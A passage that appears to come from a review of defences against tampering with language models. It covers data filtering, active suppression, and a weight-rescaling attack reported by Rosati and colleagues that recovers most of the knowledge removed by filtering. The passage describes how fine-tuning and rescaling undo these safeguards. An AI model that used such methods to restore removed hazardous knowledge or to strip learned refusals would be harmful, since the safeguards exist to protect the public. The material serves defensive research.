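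They then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Catching up now took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and suppression did little harm to general performance. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed.

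This is one of the few results in which larger models gained more resistance from a defence, so it offers some limited support for the idea that capacity helps. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used a different suppression strength for the largest. Larger models also see more text in training. By our calculation, the attack on the suppressed models shrank from about 0.017% of that text at the smallest size to 0.010% at the largest. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine how the suppression changes the model's internal activations, so it might use many directions or few.

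The sharpest criticism comes from Rosati and colleagues, whose experiments on rescaled weights used the models from *Deep Ignorance*. The table gives each model's accuracy after that short retraining, both on the questions it trained on and on held-out questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
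| Filtered, weights rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rescaling takes one pass through some of the weights, so any attacker could do it. It closed the whole gap on the training questions and more than half the gap on new ones, which shows that part of the measured resistance came from how the weights happened to be scaled. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, which goes slightly further than their evidence supports. The filtered model still did six points worse on new questions, although with so few runs that difference could be chance. Their attack was also much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' and used test questions instead of research papers. Repeating the 10,000-step attack on rescaled models would show how much of the resistance came from scaling.

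Filtering also cannot replace refusal when a request needs no special knowledge, such as a request for a threatening letter. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as willingness to comply. Developers can combine filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained without medical tokens learned to do so about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one. That refusal is still a learned behaviour stored in the weights, and they did not test whether it would survive tampering.
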